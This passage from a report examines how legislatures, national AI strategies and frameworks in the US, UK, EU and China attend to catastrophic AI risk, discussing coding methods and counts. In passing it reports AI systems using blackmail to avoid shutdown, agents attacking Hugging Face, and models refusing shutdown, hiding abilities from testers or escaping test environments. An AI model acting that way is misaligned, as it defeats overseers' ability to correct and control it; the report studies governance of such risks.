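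A coder who stopped there could reasonably label the passage as geopolitical rivalry and treat the film as an illustration of what losing would mean. But Krishnamoorthi went on to say that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe. He announced a bill, the AGI Safety Act, that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with laws that apply to humans. If he had been worried only about China's AI, he would have had little reason to restrain American companies.

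The passage is about both loss of control and rivalry with China, and multi-label coding can record both. With single-label coding, the choice depends on whether the coder is labeling the passage or the whole opening statement. Loss of control fits the passage better because the bill addresses that problem. But the passage takes up only 24 of the statement's 80 transcript lines, and much of the rest is about China, so a coder labeling the whole statement would probably choose rivalry.

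The table shows, separately, whether each of five members at the hearing said that people might lose control of an AI system and whether they treated AI as a contest between countries.

| Member | Remark | Loss of control | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi | A rogue AI army, China's push for AGI, and a bill covering both countries' systems | yes | yes |
| Moran | AI may do its own research in ways people can't control; how can the US benefit and China not? | yes | yes |
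| Tokuda | Could China, Russia or the US lose control and create an independent AI actor? | yes | no |
| Dunn | Should he worry about a model that resorted to blackmail to avoid being switched off? | yes | no |
| Ritchie Torres | The first country to reach superintelligence will probably be the century's superpower | no | yes |

A keyword search for "superintelligence" would return Torres's remark as a false hit. Tokuda's question mentions two of America's rivals, but the danger she describes would threaten every country, whoever caused it, so a coder who marked every mention of China as rivalry would misclassify it.

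The transcript also limits what a coder can see. The film clip appears only as "Video shown", so a reader wouldn't know what the committee had watched without Krishnamoorthi's description. Tokuda ran out of time and asked for written answers, so a count based on the transcript would include her question but none of the replies.

### Debates in the British parliament

On 10 December 2025, British MPs spent about 90 minutes debating AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where members don't vote on the subject. Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the official record, has the full text. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who secured the debate, defined AI safety as the possibility that AI could directly harm or kill people through autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, biological threats or escape from human control. This is close to the middle definition of catastrophic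 risk, but most of the MPs who spoke after him talked about other things.

Sixteen MPs gave speeches, and four more only intervened in other people's speeches. Two of the sixteen, Mohamed and Ben Lake, discussed loss of control substantively. Lake called for a global ban on developing superintelligence until people could understand and control it. Five others mentioned the subject briefly. Sarah Russell, for example, worried about technologies that seem able to copy themselves, then spent most of her speech on gender bias. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, acknowledged that colleagues had raised existential risk but thought it naive to expect hostile states to follow international protocols.

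| What the speech had to include | Speeches out of 16 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, in substance | 2 | 13% |
| Loss of control, at least a mention | 7 | 44% |
| Any catastrophic risk, at least a mention | 9 | 56% |
| Harm from chatbots | 7 | 44% |

The second row is a generous count because it includes Neil Duncan-Jordan's warning against "the technology controlling us", which may have been about the power of technology companies. The third row adds an MP who referred to a Californian bill on catastrophic harm and the minister, who mentioned tests related to biological weapons.

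Counting minutes instead of speeches would give loss of control a larger share. Mohamed's opening speech lasted about 24 minutes, including interruptions, while the chair gave other backbenchers three minutes each. His and Lake's speeches took up about 31% of the time before Mohamed's closing remarks. But Mohamed spent much of his speech on medicine, jobs, energy and scams, and he had more time because he had secured the debate.

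At least one legislator thinks the focus on catastrophe is too narrow. In a speech, Shockat Adam criticised the government for renaming the AI Safety Institute because he thought the change moved its work away from bias, discrimination and freedom of expression and towards cybercrime, "biohacking" and national security. He said the security dangers were important too, so a coder should record attention to both groups of issues.

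The minister, Kanishka Narayan, didn't mention loss of control, superintelligence or extinction in his reply. But in a written answer a week later, he said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention", according to a House of Lords Library briefing. A researcher who counted only debates would have missed that answer.

The Library wrote the briefing for a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron had asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable, after the head of the security service MI5 warned about AI systems that might evade human control. In his speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Fairfax asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and promote an international ban. The head of MI5 had been more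 cautious, saying that he wasn't forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and describing himself as broadly optimistic about technology.

Neither debate shows how much of Parliament's discussion of AI concerns catastrophe. People who wanted to discuss the subject arranged both debates, and Fairfax's question was specifically about control, so a high share in either is unsurprising. A better denominator would be every speech on AI, including those in debates on health or policing. The Helsinki project comes closer to this, but it didn't separate catastrophe from other risks.

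Advocacy groups helped with both speeches. Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI, and Fairfax said ControlAI had helped him prepare his. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence and, according to the House of Lords Library, has the support of more than 100 parliamentarians. The speeches still count as attention, since Mohamed and Fairfax chose to give them. But a rise in such speeches could reflect a well-organised campaign as well as growing concern among members, and it might not last if the campaign ended.

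Research on other parliaments could eventually allow comparisons. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Suter, Ma, Pöhlmann and Meckel on how politicians framed AI in parliamentary debates before and after ChatGPT. A frame is a way of presenting an issue, for instance as an economic opportunity or a threat. Researchers can count frames, but a "risk" frame could include anything from lost jobs to extinction, so they would have to subdivide it to measure the share devoted to catastrophic risk.

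### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September, Senator Josh Hawley was planning a subcommittee investigation of OpenAI's role. Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a closed briefing for colleagues on AI's dangers and a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and House Democrats were considering a select committee on AI if they won the November elections.

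This is good evidence that several prominent legislators were working on the subject, but it doesn't measure the subject's share of congressional attention. LaCasse set out to describe activity on AI safety and doesn't say how much time Congress spent on chatbots, data centres or copyright in the same weeks. The attack also wasn't the only possible cause, since people familiar with the bipartisan bill said its main motivation was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction.

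Journalists had reported similar shifts in legislators' awareness before. After the June 2025 hearing, the weekly AI newsletter Transformer said in *Washington is waking up to AGI* that members had shown an awareness "unthinkable just months ago". The article quoted or named seven of the 14 members who spoke, but only four had raised loss of control. The writer recalled a similar moment in spring 2023 and admitted that it might be wishful thinking to see this change as more lasting.

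In April 2026, three months before the attack, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on the website of Representative Dave Min's office, says the discussion "took a turn toward the existential". Of the eight members it quotes or describes, only Eli Crane clearly raised an existential danger, asking whether people might be "engineering our own destruction". Others talked about pornographic images, sensitive government data, energy use and the benefits of AI in factories. John McGuire worried that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. Under the narrow definition, this could count as a system resisting the people responsible for it, though McGuire was concerned that soldiers would be unable to use force.

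The news report shows that at least some members were raising existential worries before the summer. It can't reliably show what share of the roundtable those worries took up, because a reporter is more likely to quote a question about humanity's destruction than one about procurement.

A researcher could test whether the incidents changed what members talk about by comparing hearings of the same committees before and after July 2026, coding only the members' own words. One pair of hearings wouldn't be enough. Suppose 4 of 14 members raised loss of control at a hearing in 2025 and 7 of 14 did at a similar one in 2026. Even if nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would occur more than 40% of the time. The British debates of December and January could form part of a baseline for Parliament, but the comparison would need later debates with equally broad titles and similar rules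 on speaking time.

The codebook would also need to cover incidents that fall short of catastrophe. Hawley wrote to OpenAI about "AI models going rogue", which sounds like loss of control. But the attack on Hugging Face didn't cause mass casualties, so a strict severity test could exclude the letter unless he also warned of something much worse. Coders could record remarks about actual incidents separately from remarks about possible catastrophes. Otherwise a count could rise sharply after July 2026 because members were asking how a company let its agents escape, even if no more of them were talking about mass death.

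## What national AI strategies say about catastrophic risk

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) found that 95 of the 205 countries and territories it searched had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. A strategy covers a government's plans for AI as a whole, so it can show how catastrophic risk ranks against research funding, skills and growth. But strategies, like speeches, are rarely binding, so a government can usually include a paragraph on catastrophe without committing to act on it. Nobody seems to have published the share of strategies that contain such a paragraph, and the researchers who came closest were studying other questions.

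### The OECD's collection

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has collected AI policies from governments since 2019 for its AI Policy Observatory. It publishes them in a database called the Policy Navigator. *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* reports a total of more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations.

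Governments appoint national contact points to submit entries to the OECD's AI policy database. According to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), OECD experts also update entries, and users can see who last changed each one. The OECD's *Guidance to National Contact Points contributing to the OECD database*, last updated in February 2023, lists three questions for contact points: which bodies coordinate AI policy, what the government is doing to carry out the OECD's recommendations on matters such as research and skills, and how it is responding to ethical challenges. "Safety" and "security" appear only in the third question, in a list with fairness, transparency and other concerns.

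Contact points then choose from 25 policy instruments, such as a national strategy or a new regulation, and say which of the OECD's AI Principles the initiative addresses. The survey's closest match to a category for catastrophic risk is the principle on robustness, security and safety, which is about as broad as the wide definition.

The total partly reflects how much effort people put into collecting entries. It was over 800 in February 2023. *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), a page of the older database, gives a total of over 1,000 in March 2025. That July, *Introducing GAIIN* (Price, 2025) reported the launch of the redesigned Navigator, which had over 1,300. Governments probably didn't start 300 AI initiatives in those four months. A conscientious contact point can also make a country look more active than another with the same policies.

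Many entries in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* are small in scope. On one page of 20 entries, one is Canada's national strategy and eleven describe software or uses of AI in public bodies, including a Turkish system that marks exam answers and a tool that helps climate negotiators compare documents. The OECD (2026) has invited governments to submit AI use cases and tools as well as policies, which may explain some of these entries.

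Suppose 80 of the database's 1,300 entries are national strategies, and 20 of those strategies are the only entries that address catastrophic risk. Then 25% of the strategies address it, but only 1.5% of all entries do. If governments added 300 chatbots to the database, the second figure would fall to 1.25% even if their views on catastrophic risk had not changed.

The listing gives only a paragraph on each initiative. Its paragraph on Canada's strategy names the six main parts but doesn't mention AI safety, although the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls security and safety "paramount" in the strategy and promises stronger national AI safety capabilities. A coder who read only the OECD's summary would exclude the strategy even under the wide definition. A search of the 20 summaries for "frontier" would find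 only one match, about an Indonesian health task force that uses "frontier AI technology".

The Navigator is also updated unevenly. Oxera (2026), an economics consultancy, maps European AI policies using the Navigator's data. For the map's June 2026 edition, it added four policies that the Navigator lacked, corrected some titles and links, and removed six policies that had expired in 2025. The overview in the Navigator's entry about itself, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), still read "To be determined" after an OECD analyst updated the entry in December 2025.

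### What researchers have counted

Faveri and Bhasin avoided the problem of summaries by reading the strategies themselves, 74 national ones from 2017 to 2025 and three regional ones. They wrote a codebook from the patterns they found in a first reading, then reread every strategy and recorded which codes were present, with the supporting passage. Support for AI research appeared in 71 of the 74 national strategies and ethical use in 68, but human rights appeared as a goal in only 23 and national security in 15.

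Three of the codes mention safety: "Ensure Safety and Security", "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks". None sets a minimum level of harm, so a strategy could qualify for all three by promoting reliable medical software. There is no code for existential or catastrophic risk.

Most other researchers chose a few broad themes. *How countries write their AI futures* (Antoine and Chalmers) scored the latest strategies of 56 countries and sorted the countries into four groups. *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) compared 25 countries and concluded that support for innovation still dominates their strategies. Radu's earlier *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* examined how a dozen governments divided AI governance between public and private bodies. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) counted keywords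 in laws and policy papers.

| Study | Corpus | Period | What the researchers coded | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faveri and Bhasin | 74 national and 3 regional strategies | 2017–2025 | goals, approaches and principles | three safety codes |
| Antoine and Chalmers | 56 countries | latest strategy of each | ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce, climate | regulation |
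| Radu | 25 countries | January 2018 to June 2025 | eight dimensions, from public investment to sustainability | ethics and responsible AI |
| *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* | a dozen countries | 2017–2019 | forms of governance | oversight institutions |
| Koundouri and colleagues | 11 countries and the EU | documents available by May 2025 | ten keywords | "risk" and "safe" |

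Two more studies can't fill the gap. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023) rates strategies high, medium or low on six attributes, such as data management. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) takes its strategies from the OECD's collection but gives their number only as "15-20", so a theme found in three strategies could have a share anywhere from 15% to 20%.

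Koundouri and colleagues come closest to a finding about catastrophic risk, reporting that the term AGI appears in none of the official documents they examined. This is evidence about the documents' vocabulary more than their subject matter, because one of them, the EU AI Act, regulates general-purpose models with systemic risk without using the term.

The keyword figures are percentages of each document's words. "Risk" makes up 0.885% of the words in the EU AI Act, but many of those mentions are in the phrase "high-risk", a legal category that includes hiring software. The figure for the Chinese text is 0.046%. All the non-zero figures for that text are roughly multiples of 0.046%, which suggests that it has about 2,200 words and uses "risk" only once, so a second mention would have doubled the figure.

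The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), produced by two research centres, one of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, measures countries' preparedness on AI safety rather than the share of attention they give it. According to a summary by ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, it rates 40 countries on six aspects of AI safety, including the prevention of existential risk, and finds that many are poorly prepared for such risks. A country with one excellent safety institute and 200 unrelated AI programmes could score well while giving the subject a tiny share of its attention.

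### Why silence isn't zero

Neither Antoine and Chalmers nor Radu looked for catastrophic risk, so their results can't show that it was absent from national strategies. If a government had written ten pages on keeping advanced AI under human control, Antoine and Chalmers would probably have scored them under regulation, and Radu under regulation or responsible AI. Neither result would distinguish those pages from ten pages on credit scoring.

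The lack of a code for catastrophic risk in Faveri and Bhasin's codebook is slightly more informative, because they took their codes from the strategies. They even made codes for themes that few governments raised, such as using the media to explain AI. If many strategies had devoted a chapter to catastrophic risk, the researchers would probably have made a code for it. But they could easily have coded scattered paragraphs under safety, so the missing code is weak evidence against prominent treatment and almost no evidence against brief mentions.

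Governments may also discuss catastrophe in other documents. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that national security appears in so few AI strategies because many countries have separate security strategies. Countries could be covering AI-assisted weapons there too. When a government has several AI documents, the result can depend on which one researchers choose. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of 2025 and say that the shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere on their map.

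### Strategies written before 2023

Of Faveri and Bhasin's 74 national strategies, 51 date from before 2023. Most of their authors finished before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and all of them before the first international AI Safety Summit a year later. If $s_{\text{old}}$ is the share of these 51 that address catastrophic risk and $s_{\text{new}}$ the share of the other 23, the cumulative share is

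$$s = \frac{51}{74}\,s_{\text{old}} + \frac{23}{74}\,s_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose 1 of the older strategies and 8 of the newer ones address catastrophic risk. The share is then 12% across all strategies, but 35% among those since 2023. If none of the older strategies addressed it, the recent share would be 3.2 times the overall share, however many newer ones did.

Some evidence suggests that newer strategies pay more attention to safety. Faveri and Bhasin say that governments' second strategies give more weight to safety frameworks, and Azin and Zandhessami see more emphasis on risk management in strategies from 2021 onwards. Neither pair counts catastrophic risk separately. Not every government is shifting towards safety, however. Koundouri and colleagues describe Japan's recent policy as a turn towards innovation, with the stated aim of becoming the world's most AI-friendly country.

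Comparing all the old strategies with all the new ones would also confuse changes over time with differences between countries. The 2024 strategies include those of Jamaica, Nigeria and Zambia, whose governments may have less reason to write about controlling frontier models because no company trains such models there. Comparing an old and a new strategy from the same country avoids this problem.

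Canada is a good example because its 2017 strategy was probably the world's first and it published a new one in June 2026. Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada’s National AI Strategy* describes the 2017 strategy as focused mainly on research and talent, and quotes the 2026 strategy as acknowledging that "the risks of AI are real". The first of six parts in the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is about protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy. The table applies some of Faveri and Bhasin's codes to these descriptions.

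| Code | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | main focus | yes |
| Build human capacity | main focus | yes |
| Public sector AI adoption | not a main focus | yes |
| Infrastructure development | not a main focus | yes |
| International cooperation | not a main focus | yes |
| Ensure safety and security | not a main focus | yes |

The newer strategy meets the wide definition of catastrophic risk because it promises to strengthen AI safety capabilities. That promise alone doesn't meet the middle definition, which requires a passage about mass harm or loss of control. Neither do the privacy laws, online safety laws and secure government systems that the government mentions with it.

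Keeping old versions of a strategy in the corpus, as Faveri and Bhasin do, can also change a country's share. Canada also updated its strategy in 2022, emphasizing productivity and research. If only the 2026 version meets the wide definition, counting all versions gives Canada a share of 1 in 3, while counting only the latest gives 1 in 1.

### How to measure the missing share

A small team could measure the share for national strategies in a few months. The team could start with the OECD's collection, keep only the national strategies, check them against Faveri and Bhasin's list of 95 countries, and download the full texts. Ten of the 95 strategies were inaccessible when Faveri and Bhasin looked, which leaves 85. If a strategy takes three hours to read and code, two people can each read and code all 85 in a combined 510 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person. There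 would be no sampling error because the team would read every available strategy.

The rest of the OECD's collection needs a separate estimate. The team could draw 200 of those entries at random and check the underlying document for each. If none of the 200 addressed catastrophic risk, the true share would probably be below 1.5%.

Leaving out texts that aren't in English would distort the result. Faveri and Bhasin say they excluded 11 strategies for this reason, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as not in English. Those 20 include six of the eight Spanish-speaking countries in the Americas with an accessible strategy. Machine translation is good enough for a first reading. A speaker of the language should then check every passage that might qualify, along with a random sample of the rest, because Spanish *seguridad* and German *Sicherheit*, like Chinese *anquan*, can mean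 either safety or security.

The team could code the strategies as *Regulating AI* does, matching each explicit mention of a risk to the MIT taxonomy. Coders would record whether the passage meets a severity test, so that one reading produces the narrow, middle and wide shares. They should also separate mentions from substantive treatment, and assign the highest level to commitments with a budget, a deadline or a named responsible agency.

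If two coders read the strategies independently, the team could estimate how many relevant ones both missed, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one coder correctly flags 12 strategies, the other correctly flags 10, and 8 are on both lists, so they have found 14 between them. The second coder found 8 of the first coder's 12, or two thirds. If the second coder also found two thirds of all the relevant strategies, there are 15 in total and both coders missed one. The estimate would be too low if some passages were hard for everyone to spot, so a language model should also search the texts, and a person should check what it finds.

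Finally, the team should code the older strategy of every country that has replaced one. Coders should not read the documents in date order, because those who expect concern to rise may be more likely to find that it did. If 25 countries had both an older and a newer strategy, and 7 added catastrophic risk while 1 dropped it, that would be fairly good evidence of a real increase, because the comparison would cover the same countries at both times.

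## Comparing the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China

National AI strategies are much the same kind of document in every country, but the texts and institutions that deal with frontier AI differ far more. The EU has one long regulation, American legislators have written hundreds of bills, Britain has an institute without a statute, and China has party plans, government measures and technical standards with different legal force.

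The choice of unit alone can decide a comparison. The EU AI Act contains rules on systemic risk, so if each general AI statute counts once, the EU's share is 100%. Counting by chapter gives 8%, because one of the act's 13 chapters covers general-purpose models. Counting by article gives 3.5%, because four of its 113 articles deal mainly with systemic risk. If the EU had passed the same rules as 13 separate laws, its share of laws would have been 8%, although companies would have had the same duties.

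Legal force is just as hard to compare. A Chinese Five-Year Plan doesn't regulate AI developers directly, but it shapes budgets and regulators' agendas for years. A coder who gave extra weight only to binding texts would rank the plan below a minor regulation on labelling synthetic images.

### The EU

Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act set out which general-purpose models count as having systemic risk. Article 55 requires their developers to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 90, a panel of scientists can alert the European Commission to new dangers. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

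Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright contain one commitment each, and the Safety and Security chapter contains ten. Developers who sign that chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three largely match the middle definition of catastrophic risk.

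The EU's share is 3.5% when measured by the AI Act's articles and 83% when measured by the code of practice's commitments. The second figure is much higher because the code covers only general-purpose models, while the act also covers hiring software, medical devices and much else. The 3.5% better reflects the range of AI that the EU regulates, but it understates how much detail the EU devotes to catastrophic risk, since ten of the code's commitments elaborate a few paragraphs of the act's Article 55.

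### The UK and the United States

Britain has no general AI statute, so the share of such statutes devoted to catastrophic risk is undefined. A wider count that included the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would put the share at 0%. Neither count would capture the work of the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for their ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and studies how people might lose control of them. The Institute relies on developers to give it access voluntarily.

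Money is a more useful measure for Britain. The institute has reported an annual budget of £66 million. In June 2025 the government promised £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which mostly covers computing power and wider use of AI. Spread evenly over four years, that is £500 million a year. The institute's budget is about 13% of this if the £2 billion includes it, and 12% of the combined total if it doesn't. Both figures are upper limits for the middle definition, because the institute also works on criminal misuse and on AI's effects on society. They would also fall if the total included AI spending by the armed forces or the health service.

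In the United States, 5.6% of federal AI documents mention loss of control. Bills on frontier AI make up only about 1% of state AI bills on the broader trackers, but such bills have become law in California and New York.

### China's frameworks and standards

The fullest Chinese text on frontier risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document written by a standards committee called TC260 under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, the drafters of the first version, from September 2024, could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle on preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China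 Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control in the second version.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a box on reported cases of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also calls for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

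The share of the framework that concerns loss of control depends on which of its lists a researcher uses.

| List | Items | On loss of control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of governance | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Risks inherent in AI technology | 17 | 1 | 6% |

Because of the *anquan* label, all 17 inherent risks count under the wide definition, including biased algorithms, badly labelled training data, and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software. By this count, export controls get as much attention as models that act against their instructions.

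Listing more risks lowers the share of each one. According to the Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (OhmyNews, 2026), the Chinese framework covers all the disasters that worry American legislators and adds subjects such as cognitive warfare and threats to cultural diversity. If the drafters had left out ten of the other inherent risks, the share for loss of control would have been 14% instead of 6%, without any added text on the subject.

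A coder should read China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 rather than the official announcement of it. The state news agency Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), includes the phrase "safe and controllable" but nothing specific about catastrophe or escape from human control.

### From guidance to obligation in China

In 2024, Chinese officials wrote most freely about frontier risk in the documents with the least legal force. In the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng of the Beijing-based AI safety group Concordia AI arranges the country's policies from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The binding rules covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and focused on social stability and data security. A February 2024 technical document from the standards committee TC260 advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological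 or chemical weapons, but set no concrete tests. When the committee began turning that document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft omitted these long-term risks.

Ng points out that regulators could easily extend the existing rules by asking developers to include biological weapons in the safety assessments they already have to do before registering their models. A count of the rules' text would not show how easily the rules could be extended.

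Some later measures have more force. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and, according to the Reuters report, requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agents. An AI clause added to the Cybersecurity Law creates no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A researcher who counted laws would include the clause but might leave out the agent policy, which seems more relevant.

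Much of the work on agents is about everyday failures. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers a TC260 report that proposes eight new standards and deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, so a coder could reasonably code it as a mention under the narrow definition. Agent safety is one of six priorities (17%) in TC260's 2026 plan for AI safety standards, but the share for loss of control must be smaller.

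TC260 has since set up a separate working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that the group discussed 16 proposed national standards in May. These would make a good small corpus because they are the same kind of document and a team could code them in a few days.

### Concordia AI's counts

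China's most authoritative plan, the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, gives catastrophic risk almost no explicit attention. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) examines all 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The only specific risks it finds are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, none of which is a catastrophic risk. The plan gives much more attention to jobs, with passages on monitoring AI's effect on employment, retraining workers and helping people who lose work.

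The plan does include safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which officials could use in a catastrophe. Concordia AI expects interest in AI emergencies to remain high and thinks general mechanisms make sense in a five-year plan. The zero count is therefore good evidence that the planners didn't name catastrophic risks, but weak evidence that they dismissed them. Concordia AI doesn't report how many of the 30 mentions concern safety, so the plan's share under the wide definition is unknown.

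Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over six months. Converting this count to a share would require the total number of Chinese AI papers, and the share would still describe scientists' attention rather than the government's.

Concordia AI follows Chinese policy closely, but it specialises in AI safety, so its newsletters aren't a random sample of Chinese documents. They also report cases where catastrophic risk gets less priority. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk of losing control of highly general AI but gives it medium-to-low priority, because the authors consider it unlikely in the near term.

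The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the British institute. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) think it gives more prominence to experts who seem genuinely worried about catastrophe. They also say safety came second to economic growth as a policy priority, and the Five-Year Plan seems to have the same ranking.

### One taxonomy for three jurisdictions

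A comparison can avoid depending on local labels such as *anquan* by applying the same list of risks everywhere. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) does this for the EU, the United States and China. The researchers read eight government policies and 16 company policies line by line, without using language models, and recorded every risk they found. They grouped the resulting 314 detailed categories into 45 broader ones, then into 16 and then into four.

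| Jurisdiction | Policies read | Broader categories covered, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 | 23 (51%) |
| China | 5 | 23 (51%) |
| United States | 1 | 20 (44%) |

The American figure is uncertain, because the paper gives 20 categories in a caption and 16 in the text. It also rests entirely on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU figure includes the AI Act's recitals, which explain the law without binding anyone. When the researchers kept only mandatory requirements in the AI Act, the EU's total fell from 23 to 7. (They label these seven as high-risk and unacceptable-risk categories, so they seem to have left out the duties on systemic risk.)

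These percentages measure how many kinds of risk a government mentions, and a government could mention all 45 while giving catastrophe a single line. The category that sounds most like loss of control, "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", corresponds in China's rules for generative AI to a passage on using AI in settings such as automated control systems, medical information services and critical infrastructure. That could include an unreliable medical chatbot, which poses a very different risk from an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

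Counting the 314 detailed categories doesn't measure the share of attention either, because the count depends on how finely each topic is divided. The researchers paired each way of violating privacy with each type of sensitive data, which produced 72 categories, and did much the same for discrimination, which produced 60. These make up 42% of the 314 detailed categories but only 4 of the 45 broader ones, or 9%. Pairing every type of weapon with every way AI might help to make it could produce a similarly high percentage for catastrophic risk.

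In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) also counted how many of the same 45 categories existing safety tests for language models covered. HarmBench, which they describe as focusing on catastrophic risks, covered 12, while the broadest test covered 32. A law devoted entirely to preventing catastrophe would probably also score low, since the score depends on the number of categories covered.

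For companies, the researchers used the rules on what customers may not do with a model. They excluded developers' policies on how they test for dangerous capabilities and decide whether to release a model. This was reasonable for a study of prohibited uses, but it left out the company documents that deal most directly with catastrophic risk.

### Twenty-one instruments in one matrix

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores 21 laws, declarations and company frameworks on 29 risks. A document scores 0 if it doesn't address a risk, 1 if it only mentions it, 2 if it contains specific provisions and 3 if it also provides for enforcement. The average of all 609 scores is 0.64.

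| Group of risks | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information | 0.62 |
| Operations and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 |

If these averages are right, they lend some support to critics who think that attention to catastrophe crowds out concern about jobs, since alignment and control scores more than three times as high as economic risks. But alignment and control still averages only 1.04, barely above a mention. Monitoring for AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals is among 11 risk topics with almost no coverage.

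Franklin argues that governance follows what institutions can already do. AI companies already run safety tests, so they can easily write rules about those tests, whereas dealing with lost jobs would involve labour ministries and schools.

The selection of instruments is a simpler explanation. Franklin chose them partly for their relevance to frontier AI, and such documents naturally cover the control of AI more than employment. The frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind each score 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act. Without the two frameworks, the average falls from 1.04 to 0.91. Both also score 2.3 on security and conflict, where OpenAI's framework scores 2.0, and without these three the average falls from 0.73 to 0.49. Adding a dozen national labour policies would probably also raise the score for economic risks.

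The matrix also gives the Bletchley Declaration, a short statement that governments signed at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the same weight as the AI Act.

Franklin assigned all the scores alone, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. Franklin published the scores with the supporting passages and reasoning, so others can check them, and invites disagreement. The line between scores of 2 and 3 especially needs a second opinion. After combining the 29 risks into eight groups, Franklin finds enforcement in only 2% of the 168 cells, or three or four cells. A second coder who disagreed about two cells could change that figure by half.

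The matrix is still useful for comparing particular instruments. It shows that voluntary company frameworks can cover frontier risks in more detail than a binding law does, and that no outside body enforces any of those frameworks. Franklin thinks detailed coverage by companies can give a false impression of how well the risks are governed. A count that combined laws and company policies would have the same problem.

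### How the ranking changes

The next table compares the four jurisdictions on text, legal duties and public institutions.

| | Share of a main text or corpus | Binding duties on catastrophic risk | Public institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 3.5% of the AI Act's articles | yes, across the EU | AI Office |
| United States | 5.6% of federal AI documents mention loss of control | in California, and in New York from 2027 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
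| UK | no general AI statute | none | AI Security Institute |
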